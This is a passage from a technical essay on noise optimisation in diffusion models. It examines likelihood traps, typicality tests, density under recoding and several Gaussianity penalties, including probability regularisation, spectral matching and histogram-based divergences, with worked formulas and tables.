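Two other kinds of generator behaved the same way. But a model trained on house numbers did not prefer CIFAR-10 photographs, so the effect is not symmetrical. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the problem as particularly common when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training set, which fits the blur experiments.

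Nalisnick and colleagues also separated the two terms of Glow's log-likelihood. House numbers had slightly less probable noise than CIFAR-10 photographs, as one would hope, but their higher volume term outweighed the difference. In that case, the noise's probability was a better guide than the full likelihood. The volume term does not fully explain the paradox, which persisted in a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image.

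Despite their high likelihood, the CIFAR-10 model never generates images that look like house numbers. A gradient search might still reach such images.

### Empty translations and repetitive text

Language models show the same pattern. They assign a probability to each word given the words before it, and the probability of a text is the product of these probabilities. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) looked for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Because every added word lowers the probability, their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. This let it find the most probable translation without trying every text.

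The optimum was an empty translation for 51.8 per cent of the sentences. The optimal translations scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Beam search, the usual approximate method, scored 30.3, mainly because it missed the optimum for more than half of the sentences. With a larger model, the optimum was still empty for 25.8 per cent.

Much of this failure concerned output length. Stahlberg and Byrne also tried requiring the output to be as long as the human translation, and the calculation finished in time for roughly half of the sentences. On those sentences, the most probable translation scored 37.9, slightly above beam search at 37.0. Likelihood can therefore be a good guide when a task has few right answers and something else prevents the trivial output.

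Open-ended writing has no such narrow set of answers. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations that GPT-2, an early language model, wrote for given passages. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap. The least likely continuations were gibberish, and the most likely ones often repeated the passage. The estimate of the exact turning point is based on few examples, but other researchers had already seen very likely text become repetitive.

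### Penalising both extremes

If both very low and very high likelihoods are bad signs, the penalty could grow in both directions:

$$\max_z\; r(M(z)) - \beta\left(\frac{-\log p_{\text{base}}(M(z)) - H}{d}\right)^2 .$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the base model. The penalty rules out blank and blurry images whose likelihood is far above average.

Nalisnick and colleagues used the same idea in 2019 to detect unfamiliar data. Their typicality test takes a batch of $M$ images and accepts it if

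$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M -\log p(x_m) - H\right| \le \varepsilon .$$

They estimated $H$ from the training images, which worked better in practice than using the model's own samples. To set $\varepsilon$, they repeatedly drew batches of the same size from held-out images of the same kind as the training images and chose a value that would accept 99 per cent of the batches.

For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42 per cent of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while rejecting 1 per cent of genuine CIFAR-10 batches. Larger batches make the house-number images easier to detect because averaging reduces the natural spread of the likelihoods. Noise optimisation usually produces one image at a time, so a test of its output would have no batch to average over.

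In other cases larger batches did not help. A different generator, trained on pictures of clothing, gave images of letters almost exactly the same spread of likelihoods as clothing, so the test rejected only 1 per cent of batches of 25 letters. For Glow trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photographs had an average likelihood closer to the target than new faces did. Nalisnick and colleagues regard such overlaps as a fundamental limitation of using likelihoods.

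Any two-sided likelihood penalty constrains only one number, the likelihood, so an image with 16,384 values can still change in 16,383 independent directions without changing its likelihood. As Karczewski and colleagues mention, *D-Flow* found that pasting a grey patch into an image raises its likelihood. An optimiser could add such a patch and offset the increase with extra grain elsewhere, leaving the penalty at zero.

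Fair coin flips are the extreme case because every sequence of 100 flips has the same probability. The sequence 101010… therefore has exactly the expected log-likelihood, but *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) calls it atypical in all but the weakest sense. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) likewise treats a typical likelihood as necessary for realism but not sufficient. It proposes as an ideal a universal critic, which in effect combines every test of randomness a computer could run. No program can compute this critic exactly, so in practice one has to choose a limited set of tests.

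Among images with the target likelihood, optimisation favours the one with the highest reward. Similarly, *GARDO* (2025) points out that if two samples are equally likely under the reference model, their relative probability after KL-regularised training depends only on their rewards.

The two-sided penalty also needs a suitable target. Karczewski and colleagues found that typical likelihoods differ between kinds of image, with clearly different ranges for foxes and whistles. A text-to-image model would therefore need an estimate of $H$ for each prompt. Each likelihood takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations, so estimating $H$ from 100 samples would take 10,000 to 100,000 evaluations before the optimisation began.

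Zhang and colleagues ran into both problems with text. They built a sampler that favoured likely continuations but discarded any above a fixed cutoff, set at the turning point in the ratings. Across 48 prompts, it did worse than every other sampling method they compared. The cutoff removed almost nothing for some prompts and nearly half of the continuations for others. People also clearly preferred continuations from one common sampling method to equally likely ones drawn directly from the model, so likelihood evidently does not fully determine quality.

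A stricter version controls the likelihood throughout generation. Karczewski and colleagues altered the ODE so that a sample stays at a chosen quantile of log density at every noise level. They kept to the typical range because the network's predictions are accurate only there. The method let them adjust the amount of detail without noticeably harming the image. However, they did not optimise a reward, so their results do not show that the constraint would still work under reward optimisation.

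### Density depends on the coordinates

A more basic objection concerns density itself. Suppose a pixel's brightness $b$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so that its density is constant. Now store $y = b^2$ instead. The density of $y$ is $1/(2\sqrt y)$, which is 5 for a pixel with brightness 0.1 but only 0.56 for one with brightness 0.9. Dark pixels have become about nine times as dense as bright ones, although the pictures are the same. In general, an invertible recoding $f$ changes the density to

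$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that whether an image is abnormal should not depend on how a computer stores it. They prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable recoding can produce almost any ranking of points by density, even if the model of the data is perfect.

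The objection also applies to the typicality test and the two-sided penalty. One can choose coordinates in which the distribution is uniform over a cube, so that every image has exactly the expected log-likelihood and passes. Holding the distribution's shape fixed does not help either. Le Lan and Dinh construct a recoding that leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged but swaps the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier.

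The choice of coordinates matters in practice for Stable Diffusion because the model assigns densities to compressed images. An equally good compressor that arranged the compressed images differently would change the likelihoods. The image that maximises $r + \lambda\log p_{\text{base}}$ could then change, even though the tilted distribution over pictures would stay the same.

Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely choose an image format to mislead a density test, but they point out that camera settings, image processing and downsampling also recode the scene. The strong correlation with file size suggests that density in the usual coordinates consistently measures an image's detail rather than its quality.

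Coordinates cannot explain the failures in text either, because a sentence has a probability rather than a density, and relabelling the words does not change it. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their argument does not directly apply to discrete data, although they note that the way a model divides text into units can play a similar role. The empty translations show that high likelihood can mislead even when it does not depend on coordinates.

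One suggested fix is to replace the density with a ratio of two densities, $p_{\text{base}}(x)/p_{\text{background}}(x)$. Changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The KL divergence is independent of the coordinates for the same reason. However, someone has to choose the background distribution, which amounts to guessing what bad images look like. One suggested option is the distribution implied by a file compressor. This would offset much of the preference for smooth images, but PNG file size has no useful gradient, so noise optimisation would need a differentiable substitute.

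Penalties on the noise also depend on the choice of coordinates, as the recoding of the Gaussian shows, but the base model determines which coordinates to use. Its denoiser takes the noise as a grid of numbers and was trained on noise whose entries in that grid were independent Gaussians.

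## How does probability regularisation turn concentration inequalities into a penalty?

Tang and colleagues measure how far a noise vector's mean and covariance are from those of Gaussian noise. They then bound the probability that a random draw would be at least as far off, and penalise the vector when that bound is small. They call the resulting search probability-regularised noise optimisation (PRNO). The penalty depends only on the noise, so computing it takes no extra passes through the denoiser.

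### Cutting one vector into many samples

Estimating a covariance takes many samples, but noise optimisation works on one vector at a time. The solution is to cut a vector of $n$ entries into $m$ blocks of length $k$, so that $n = mk$. If the whole vector is a standard Gaussian draw, the blocks $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are $m$ independent draws from a $k$-dimensional standard Gaussian. Two numbers measure how far the blocks depart from what such draws should look like:

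$$M_1(z) = \left\|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_i\right\|, \qquad M_2(z) = \left\|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_i z_i^\top - I_k\right\| .$$

(Neither has anything to do with the noise-to-sample map $M$.) $M_1$ is the length of the average block, which should be close to zero. $M_2$ compares the blocks' covariance matrix with the identity. If the blocks are pairs $(a_i, b_i)$, the matrix is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_i z_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} \overline{a^2} & \overline{ab} \\ \overline{ab} & \overline{b^2}\end{pmatrix},$$

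where a bar means an average over all the pairs. The diagonal should be close to 1 and the off-diagonal entry, which measures correlation within the pairs, close to 0. The norm of a matrix here is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, so $M_2$ is the largest excess or shortfall of variance in any direction.

### From deviations to tail bounds

To judge whether a deviation is large, Tang and colleagues use two concentration inequalities from a textbook by the statistician Martin Wainwright. For a genuine Gaussian draw, the chance that $M_1$ exceeds a value $u$ is at most

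$$p_1(u) = \min\left\{2e^{-mu^2/(2k)},\,1\right\},$$

and the chance that $M_2$ exceeds $u$ is at most

$$p_2(u) = \min\left\{2\exp\left(-\frac m2\Big(\max\big\{\sqrt{1+u}-1-\sqrt{k/m},\,0\big\}\Big)^2\right),\,1\right\}.$$

The bound on the mean is easy to check for pairs. The average of $m$ Gaussian pairs has two independent entries, each with variance $1/m$, so its length exceeds $u$ with probability exactly $e^{-mu^2/2}$. The bound $2e^{-mu^2/4}$ is twice the square root of this probability, so it is valid but loose.

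The covariance bound comes from a bound on singular values. Stacking the blocks as rows and dividing by $\sqrt m$ gives an $m \times k$ matrix whose squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix above. With probability at least $1 - 2e^{-m\delta^2/2}$, every singular value lies within $\varepsilon = \sqrt{k/m} + \delta$ of 1. Each eigenvalue therefore differs from 1 by at most $(1+\varepsilon)^2 - 1$, so $M_2 \le (1+\varepsilon)^2 - 1$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $u$ and solving for $\delta$ gives the expression inside the exponential.

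Both formulas in the preprint have an outer max where a probability bound needs a min. This must be a misprint, because with max neither quantity could fall below 1, and the penalty would be flat where it should take effect. Tang and colleagues also report values near zero, which the printed formulas cannot produce.

### Permutations and the full objective

Cutting the vector into consecutive pairs only tests the correlation between entries that share a pair. To test other combinations, Tang and colleagues shuffle the entries before cutting. Shuffling doesn't change the vector's norm, so it doesn't change its Gaussian density either. If $z$ is a standard Gaussian draw and $\Pi$ is a permutation chosen without looking at $z$, then $\Pi z$ is also a standard Gaussian draw, and the same bounds apply. Any rotation would also work, including a Fourier transform, which is the basis for spectral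 penalties.

With $q$ permutations, usually 100 random ones, they define the indicator

$$P(z) = \min_{1\le i\le q}\;\min\left\{p_1(M_1(\Pi_i z)),\; p_2(M_2(\Pi_i z))\right\}.$$

They tracked this statistic for the black duck. The text says that a vector lies in a low-probability region if both $p_1$ and $p_2$ are low, but the formula takes the smaller of the two, so one low value is enough. The formula is the better rule, since the all-zero vector has a perfect mean and would pass if both had to be low.

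A minimum over 200 values makes a poor objective, because its gradient comes from a single permutation and can jump when another takes over. The search therefore uses an average of logarithms:

$$\max_z\; r(M(z)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\Pi\Big[\log p_1(M_1(\Pi z)) + \log p_2(M_2(\Pi z))\Big].$$

The program draws 100 new permutations at every gradient step to estimate the expectation. The weight $\gamma$ is 1 for the brightness and darkness rewards and 0.1 for the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore, which are less prone to off-distribution hacking. Tang and colleagues recommend tuning $\gamma$ for each reward and prompt on a few short runs. A larger $\gamma$ slows the rise in reward.

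The sum of logarithms is a convenient penalty but has no exact meaning as a probability. The product of $p_1$ and $p_2$ would bound the probability of both deviations occurring only if the mean and this covariance were independent, and they are not.

### A worked example

Take the 16,384 starting numbers of Stable Diffusion v1.5 and cut them into 8,192 pairs. The allowance $\sqrt{k/m}$ is then exactly 1/64.

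For the all-zero vector, every block is zero, so $M_1 = 0$ and $p_1 = 1$. The mean test therefore raises no alarm. The covariance matrix is zero as well, so $M_2 = 1$ and

$$p_2 = 2\exp\left(-4096\left(\sqrt2 - 1 - \tfrac1{64}\right)^2\right) \approx 2e^{-651}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this vector loses about 650 points. The log-density penalty would have favoured it over an ordinary draw.

Now take a vector whose pairs have exactly the right mean and covariance, and multiply it by $c$. The mean stays at zero and $M_2$ becomes $|c^2 - 1|$:

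| Norm | Share of usual length | M₂ | p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 2e⁻⁶⁵¹ |
| 64 | 50% | 0.75 | 2e⁻³⁸⁷ |
| 115.2 | 90% | 0.19 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 121.6 | 95% | 0.098 | 0.03 |
| 124.2 to 131.7 | 97% to 103% | up to 0.058 | 1 |
| 134.4 | 105% | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| 140.8 | 110% | 0.21 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

The penalty starts where $p_2$ drops below 1, at $M_2 = 0.058$. At that point the norm is about 3 per cent, or slightly more than five standard deviations, above or below its usual value. For the 819,200 numbers of a 50-step stochastic run, the penalty still starts at about five standard deviations, but that is only 0.4 per cent of the norm.

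A real draw is slightly unbalanced, which makes the penalty start a little earlier. For pairs, $M_2$ is exactly the sum of two parts: the error in the mean square of all the entries, which shuffling doesn't affect, and the imbalance and correlation of the pairing, which change with each shuffle. An ordinary vector rescaled to norm 125.1 or 130.9 is already penalised in about half of its shuffles.

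The covariance bound is very loose as a test of length. Tang and colleagues describe both inequalities as tight when $m/k$ is large, but for a vector with 95 per cent of the usual norm, $p_2$ is 0.03, while the probability of a vector that short is below $e^{-38}$ by the inequality for the squared norm. The covariance bound has to cover an error in any single direction within the blocks, whereas rescaling changes every direction at once.

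### The flat region and the push outside it

$\log p_2$ and its gradient are zero between the two thresholds. A genuine draw, shuffled at random, crosses a threshold only about once in 700 shuffles, so the covariance term has almost no effect on ordinary noise. The mean term takes effect much sooner and is nonzero for a quarter of genuine draws, though its average penalty is only 0.125 points. If every entry shifts by the same amount, $p_1$ drops below 1 once the overall mean is 1.7 standard deviations from zero.

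The flat region lets the optimiser search among vectors of ordinary length without pulling them towards the origin or one exact radius. It also allows some unusually long vectors. A vector with norm 130 incurs almost no penalty, though only about one random draw in 400 is longer.

Outside the flat region, differentiating the bounds shows how the penalty moves the noise. When $p_1$ is below 1, its gradient with respect to each block is $-\bar z/k$, where $\bar z$ is the average block. Each step therefore subtracts a little of the mean. When $p_2$ is below 1, let $w$ be the unit vector along which the variance is most wrong and $\delta$ the quantity in the exponent. If the variance is too large, the gradient for block $z_i$ is

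$$\nabla_{z_i}\log p_2 = -\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+M_2}}\,(w^\top z_i)\,w ,$$

and if it is too small the sign is reversed. Each block shrinks or stretches along the faulty direction in proportion to how far it already extends there. This gives an odd result at the origin. The all-zero vector has a very heavy penalty but a gradient of zero, because there is nothing to stretch. A search that starts from random noise would hardly ever land exactly there, and any vector slightly away from the origin gets pushed outwards.

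The same arithmetic suggests why the duck's $P(z)$ was close to zero after about 20 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam can move every entry by about 0.01 per step. If the entries kept moving in fixed directions unrelated to their starting values, 20 steps would raise the mean square from 1 to 1.04. Over 819,200 numbers, that increase alone would give a $p_2$ of about $2e^{-63}$. Real gradients change direction, so the true increase was probably smaller, but a small fraction of 0.04 would be enough to bring $P(z)$ close to zero.

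### Why the blocks are pairs

With blocks of length 1, the covariance matrix is a single number, the mean square of all the entries. It has no off-diagonal entries, so correlation isn't tested, and the checkerboard of +1 and −1 passes perfectly. Shuffling the entries doesn't change this, because neither the mean nor the mean square depends on their order.

Longer blocks allow the test to cover more correlations at once, but they weaken the bounds. A $k \times k$ covariance matrix estimated from $m$ blocks has errors even for genuine noise, and the largest error grows with $k/m$. The bound therefore has to allow a deviation of $\sqrt{k/m}$ in the singular values before it can count anything as improbable. For 16,384 entries, the effect on the all-zero vector is drastic:

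| Block length k | Blocks m | Allowance √(k/m) | p₂ for the all-zero vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 0.008 | 2e⁻¹³⁵³ |
| 2 | 8,192 | 0.016 | 2e⁻⁶⁵¹ |
| 16 | 1,024 | 0.125 | 2e⁻⁴³ |
| 64 | 256 | 0.5 | 1 |

With blocks of 64, the all-zero vector passes both tests. Longer blocks also weaken the mean test. If every entry shifts by $s$, the test's exponent is $ns^2/(2k)$, where $k$ is the block length, so doubling $k$ halves the exponent.

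Tang and colleagues compared lengths of 1, 2, 10 and 100 while optimising darkness for prompts that asked for white animals, and settled on 2. Lengths 2 and 10 did better than 1, and 100 did poorly. They attribute the weaker result at length 1 to the missing covariance and the poor result at length 100 to looser bounds. The looser bounds fit the formulas, since in a vector of 819,200 entries the allowance rises from 0.002 at length 2 to 0.11 at length 100. The covariance explanation is less convincing, because random shuffling destroys most of the correlation that pairs are supposed to reveal.

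### What shuffling removes

Averaging over all permutations makes the penalty depend only on which values occur in the vector and how often, because shuffling any rearrangement of the same values produces the same set of orders. Sorting an ordinary noise draw so that its entries rise steadily from one corner of the grid to the other would therefore leave the penalty unchanged. Li's experiments with smooth waves suggest that such noise would ruin the image.

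The off-diagonal entry of the covariance matrix shows the loss directly. Over all permutations, its average is

$$\frac{n\bar z^{\,2} - \overline{z^2}}{n-1},$$

where $\bar z$ is now the mean of all the entries and $\overline{z^2}$ their mean square. The covariance test on shuffled pairs therefore contains little beyond the mean and the length. It has some sensitivity to extreme values, which make the two halves of the pairs differ more in variance from one shuffle to the next.

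Without shuffling, comparing adjacent pairs would detect both the sorted noise and the checkerboard. In each case the two members of a pair are almost perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, so $M_2$ is about 1 and $p_2$ is about $2e^{-651}$. After a random shuffle, the checkerboard's pairs are as uncorrelated as those of real noise, so it passes the test. Including the original order among the permutations would be a simple fix. Even in an average over 101 orders, that single failure would add a penalty of about 6.4 points at $\gamma = 1$.

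### The vector repeated four times

Tang and colleagues tested $P(z)$ on their two hand-built vectors. They report a value of approximately zero for the all-zero vector, as the calculation above predicts. They also report that the vector made of four identical quarters is improbable under $P(z)$, and describe its defect as high covariance between its entries.

Random pairing hardly reveals that defect. In a vector of 16,384 entries made from 4,096 values, each entry has three copies elsewhere. A shuffle pairs an entry with one of its copies with probability 3/16,383, so only about 1.5 of the 8,192 pairs contain the same number twice. These pairs add about 0.0002 to the off-diagonal entry, which is far less than the 0.011 standard deviation of its random variation.

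The repetition remains detectable only because the vector has fewer distinct values. Its mean and mean square vary twice as much as those of a genuine draw, because they average a quarter as many independent numbers. With 100 shuffles, the smallest bound for a genuine draw is usually a $p_1$, and $P(z)$ is typically about 0.3, compared with about 0.2 for the repeated vector. Only about one repeated vector in 16 would have a $P(z)$ below 0.01. These figures hardly change for longer vectors, because the exponents depend on the number of standard deviations from the expected value.

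The calculation therefore does not reproduce the reported result, unless the vector they drew was unusual. Also testing the original order would not explain the result if the pairs were adjacent entries, because the vector would then contain 2,048 distinct pairs, each occurring four times, and $p_1$ would typically be about 0.5. If the program instead paired each entry with the one half a vector away, every pair would consist of two copies of the same number, and $p_2$ would be about $2e^{-651}$. Testing such pairs without shuffling could explain the low value, and could also help explain why pairs did better than single entries in the experiment with white animals.

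With more copies, even shuffled pairs are enough. At 64 copies, the typical $P(z)$ is about 0.0002 or lower, because so few distinct values rarely have a mean close enough to 0 and a variance close enough to 1.

### What a small bound proves

A tail bound limits the probability of an extreme result before a random draw is made. If $p_2(M_2(z)) = 10^{-6}$, then at most one Gaussian draw in a million has a covariance error larger than that of $z$. This would be strong evidence against the claim that $z$ was drawn at random. But the bound is not the probability that $z$ came from a Gaussian, which would also depend on how else $z$ might have arisen. In noise optimisation, we already know that the optimiser chose $z$.

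Tang and colleagues argue that if $P(z)$ is low, some permutation carries $z$ into a low-probability region, so $z$ itself must be improbable. This argument works only if the permutations are chosen independently of $z$, because every genuine draw has some permutation that carries it into such a region. For example, if the smaller half of the entries go in the first position of each pair and the larger half in the second, the average pair is about $(-0.8, 0.8)$ and $p_1$ is about $2e^{-2608}$. Even when the permutations are independent of $z$, the number of permutations matters. With $q$ permutations there are $2q$ bounds, and the chance that the smallest is $\delta$ or below is at most $2q\delta$. For 100 permutations, a $P(z)$ of 0.00005 or less would occur in at most 1 per cent of genuine draws. The typical value for an ordinary draw would also fall as $q$ grows, from about 0.3 to about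 0.03 with 10,000 permutations.

The same counting argument applies to choosing among random seeds. If someone generates images from 1,000 random noise vectors and keeps the highest-scoring image, the chance that its noise vector has $P(z) \leq \delta$ is at most 1,000 times the chance for a single draw. *What Is It Like to Be a Noise* (2026) notes that such methods do not drift from the Gaussian and so need no explicit Gaussianity penalty. Gradient ascent has no comparable limit, because it can construct vectors that would not appear in any feasible number of random draws.

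A bound of 1 proves even less than a small one, because it means only that these inequalities give no reason to call the mean or covariance unusual. The sorted noise shows how much structure can remain. Neither inequality involves the denoiser or the image, so Tang and colleagues rely on experiments to link improbable noise to bad pictures. Zhai and colleagues object that closeness in the noise does not imply closeness in the distribution of images.

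## Which other statistics are used to tell noise from structure?

Probability regularisation mostly checks a noise vector's mean and length, because shuffling destroys any pattern in the order of the entries. Other Gaussianity penalties range from checking length alone to comparing neighbouring entries and spatial frequencies.

### Length, mean and variance

Like *D-Flow*, Samuel and colleagues use the chi distribution of the norm as a prior over starting noise. Its negative logarithm is the norm penalty:

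$$\mathcal L_{\text{norm}}(z) = \frac{\|z\|^2}{2} - (d-1)\log\|z\| .$$

*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) attributes the same penalty to ReNO, a 2024 method for optimising the noise of one-step image generators. The penalty's gradient, $z\,(1-(d-1)/\|z\|^2)$, is parallel to $z$, so it can change a vector's length but not its direction.

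The KL penalty comes from variational autoencoders, an older family of image generators. It fits a bell curve to the entries, with their mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and measures the KL divergence of that curve from the standard one:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}(z) = \tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2-1\right).$$

Multiplied by $d$, this is almost exactly the amount by which the norm penalty exceeds its minimum, plus $-\frac d2\log(1-\mu^2/\overline{z^2})$, where $\overline{z^2}$ is the mean square of the entries. The extra term penalises a nonzero mean. A vector of ones has the right length, so its norm penalty is close to the minimum, but its KL penalty is infinite.

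Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and equals 3 for any Gaussian. The kurtosis penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{kurt}}(z) = \left(\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\left(\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4-3\right)^2 .$$

The kurtosis penalty was designed to make neural network weights less sensitive to rounding. Because the formula standardises the entries first, noise of any magnitude passes. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 has a kurtosis of 1 and fails, but the penalty can't correct it because 1 is the lowest possible kurtosis and the gradient there is zero.

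Hwang and colleagues treat all three as ways of matching moments, the averages of the entries' powers. Only the standard Gaussian has the moments 0, 1, 0, 3, 0, 15 and so on. Matching more moments would constrain the values more tightly, but no moment depends on where the values sit in the grid.

In an experiment with FLUX, an image model with 65,536 noise numbers, Hwang and colleagues started from a checkerboard and minimised each penalty for 10,000 steps. A strong checkerboard remained with the norm, KL and kurtosis penalties, because their gradient at each entry depends only on that entry's value and on averages over the whole vector. Equal entries therefore change by the same amount, and a checkerboard with two values can only turn into another checkerboard with two values.

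These penalties take very little time. *What Is It Like to Be a Noise* measured 0.41 milliseconds per step for the KL penalty and 0.46 for the norm penalty.

### Matching the power spectrum

A Fourier transform writes the noise vector as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The strengths of the waves reveal patterns that moments miss, since a checkerboard puts all its power into a few frequencies. For a vector of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers, the scaled magnitude $r_k = |\hat z_k|/\sqrt D$ at almost every frequency $k$ follows the density

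$$f(r) = 2r\,e^{-r^2}, \qquad r\ge 0,$$

with an average power $r^2$ of 1.

Hwang and colleagues show why scoring every frequency by $-\log f(r_k)$ and adding up the results fails. Each score is lowest at the densest point, $r = 1/\sqrt2$, so minimising the sum repeats the densest-point problem at each frequency. It pushes every magnitude to 0.707, whereas the magnitudes in real noise vary widely, with a mean of 0.886 and a standard deviation of 0.463. The resulting norm is also too small. The average power across frequencies equals the mean square of the entries, so a spectrum with every magnitude at 0.707 gives a mean square of ½. For Stable Diffusion v1.5, the norm would fall from 128 to 90.5.

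Their remedy is to average the magnitudes over random groups of 16 frequencies and compare each group's average with a target:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{power}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{B\in\mathcal B}\left|\frac1{16}\sum_{k\in B} r_k - 0.875\right| .$$

The average of 16 independent magnitudes has a standard deviation of only 0.116, so a fixed target suits it much better than it suits a single magnitude. The magnitudes within a group can still vary, as long as their average matches the target. Averaging also reduces the effect of two frequencies, the overall mean and the fastest alternation, whose magnitudes follow a different distribution.

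The complete penalty adds the errors in the first two moments:

$$\mathcal L = |\mu| + \left|\sqrt{\overline{z^2}}-1\right| + 25\,\mathcal L_{\text{power}} .$$

Grouping weakens the pull towards a flat spectrum but doesn't remove it. A random draw scores about 2.3, almost all of which comes from ordinary variation between groups. A vector whose magnitudes are all exactly 0.875 scores about 0.13, although no random draw would look like that. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a low value doesn't guarantee Gaussian noise.

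The power spectrum is also related to the covariance test of Tang and colleagues. Transforming the spectrum back gives the autocorrelation, the average product of entries a given distance apart. If the spectrum is flat, this average is zero at every distance except zero. Hwang and colleagues use this to argue that lowering their penalty also lowers the covariance error. Their argument assumes that correlations depend only on distance. If they also depend on position, positive correlation inside the blocks could cancel negative correlation across their boundaries in the average.

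A fast Fourier transform takes on the order of $D\log D$ operations, compared with $Dk$ per shuffle for covariances in blocks of length $k$. In the checkerboard experiment, the spectral method ran about 50 times as fast as probability regularisation. *What Is It Like to Be a Noise* measured 0.71 milliseconds per step.

### One noise image as a distribution

*What Is It Like to Be a Noise* starts from the KL divergence between the distribution that produced $z$ and a Gaussian. We can't compute this divergence from a single vector, so we have to choose a distribution to stand in for the one that produced $z$. A distribution concentrated at $z$ gives the squared-length penalty, which pulls $z$ towards the origin. A Gaussian fitted to the entries of $z$ gives the KL penalty. The paper instead uses a smoothed histogram of the entries and a second smoothed histogram of neighbouring pairs of entries.

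To build the histogram $\hat p$, the method places a small Gaussian bump of width $s$ at every entry and averages the bumps. For single entries, the divergence is then approximately

$$K_1 = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\log\hat p(z_i)+\tfrac12 z_i^2+\tfrac12\log 2\pi\right].$$

The first term grows when values cluster, and the second when they lie far from zero. The same calculation on adjacent pairs $(z_i,z_j)$, with a two-dimensional histogram, gives $K_2$. If neighbours are independent, $K_2 = 2K_1$. Any excess over $2K_1$ is their mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one neighbour reduces uncertainty about the other.

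Simply adding up the pairs counts each pixel several times. In a grid where every pixel has four neighbours, there are two pairs per pixel and each pixel belongs to four of them. The Bethe approximation, a method from statistical physics, removes the three surplus copies:

$$K \approx 2K_2 - 3K_1 = K_1 + 2I .$$

The corrected estimate therefore counts each pixel's own value and its share of the links to its neighbours. In a test on Gaussian fields with a known divergence, the estimate from single pixels only was 22 to 27 per cent too low, and the estimate from uncorrected pairs was more than 200 per cent too high. The corrected estimate was within about 5 per cent of the true value. These fields suited the method because their correlations came from links between nearest neighbours, exactly as the approximation assumes.

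Neighbouring pairs contain little information about broad patterns, so the penalty also uses half-size and quarter-size copies of the noise. To halve the size, it averages each 2 × 2 square and multiplies by 2. The average of four independent Gaussian numbers has half their standard deviation, so the multiplication restores it. Averaging preserves a broad pattern, so the multiplication doubles it. In a test with a coarse checkerboard, the divergence for single pixels rose from 1.6 at full size to 2.9 at half size and 8.6 at quarter size. The complete penalty weights the three sizes by 1, ½ and ¼.

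Comparing every entry with every other would take $N^2$ operations. Comparing each entry with 128 fixed bins instead makes the work proportional to $N$. At 15 milliseconds per step, this is still the slowest penalty in the paper's comparison. The time matters less when generation is slow, as with FLUX, where Hwang and colleagues needed about 1.2 seconds for each update.

### Three terms for video models

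For video models with up to 921,600 noise numbers, Seo and colleagues add three penalties with adjustable weights:

$$\lambda_1\left(\|z\|-\sqrt d\right)^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{k}\left\|\hat\Sigma-I_k\right\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_3}{B}\sum_{b=1}^B\left(\hat p_b-\bar p\right)^2 .$$

StressDream's explanatory page also gives the length term as $(\|z\|^2-d)^2$. Near the shell, this is about $4d$ times as large as the other form, so copying it with the same weight would have a very different effect.

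In the second term, $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of shuffled blocks of length $k$, much as in probability regularisation. The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds the squared errors of all the matrix's entries instead of taking only the error in the worst direction. With $m$ blocks, a random draw scores $(k+1)/m$ on average, so the term is small for genuine noise only when $m$ is much larger than $k$, as Seo and colleagues note.

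One of their own settings breaks this condition. For a model of robot arms with 57,600 noise numbers, they used 240 blocks of length 240. A random draw then scores 1.004 on average, and the all-zero vector scores exactly 1. By the formula, this term alone is lowest for noise at about 71 per cent of the usual length. The length term prevents any harm because, at the published weights, shrinking the noise that far would lower this term by about 0.05 but raise the length term by nearly 1,000.

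The third term applies a two-dimensional Fourier transform to each unshuffled layer of the noise. It averages the power within each of $B$ frequency bands, giving $\hat p_b$, and penalises differences from the overall average $\bar p$. Because it compares bands with each other, it does not penalise noise that is uniformly too weak or too strong.

Computing the shuffled covariances takes the most work. For the largest model, Seo and colleagues averaged over 1,000 shuffles with blocks of 192, which takes about 180 billion multiplications per update. Graphics cards do these quickly, whereas generating one video with this model takes one to two minutes.

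### The same vectors under every penalty

The table below applies the formulas to vectors of 16,384 entries, arranged as four 64 × 64 layers as in Stable Diffusion v1.5. The wave stands in for a picture. Half its variance comes from one smooth cycle across each layer, and the other half from random noise. The spike has one entry of 128 and zeros everywhere else. The penalties have different units, so the values in each row should be compared with that row's value for a random draw.

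| Penalty | Random draw | All zeros | Random, half length | Checkerboard | Half noise, half wave | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm, above its minimum | 0.5 | ∞ | 5,200 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
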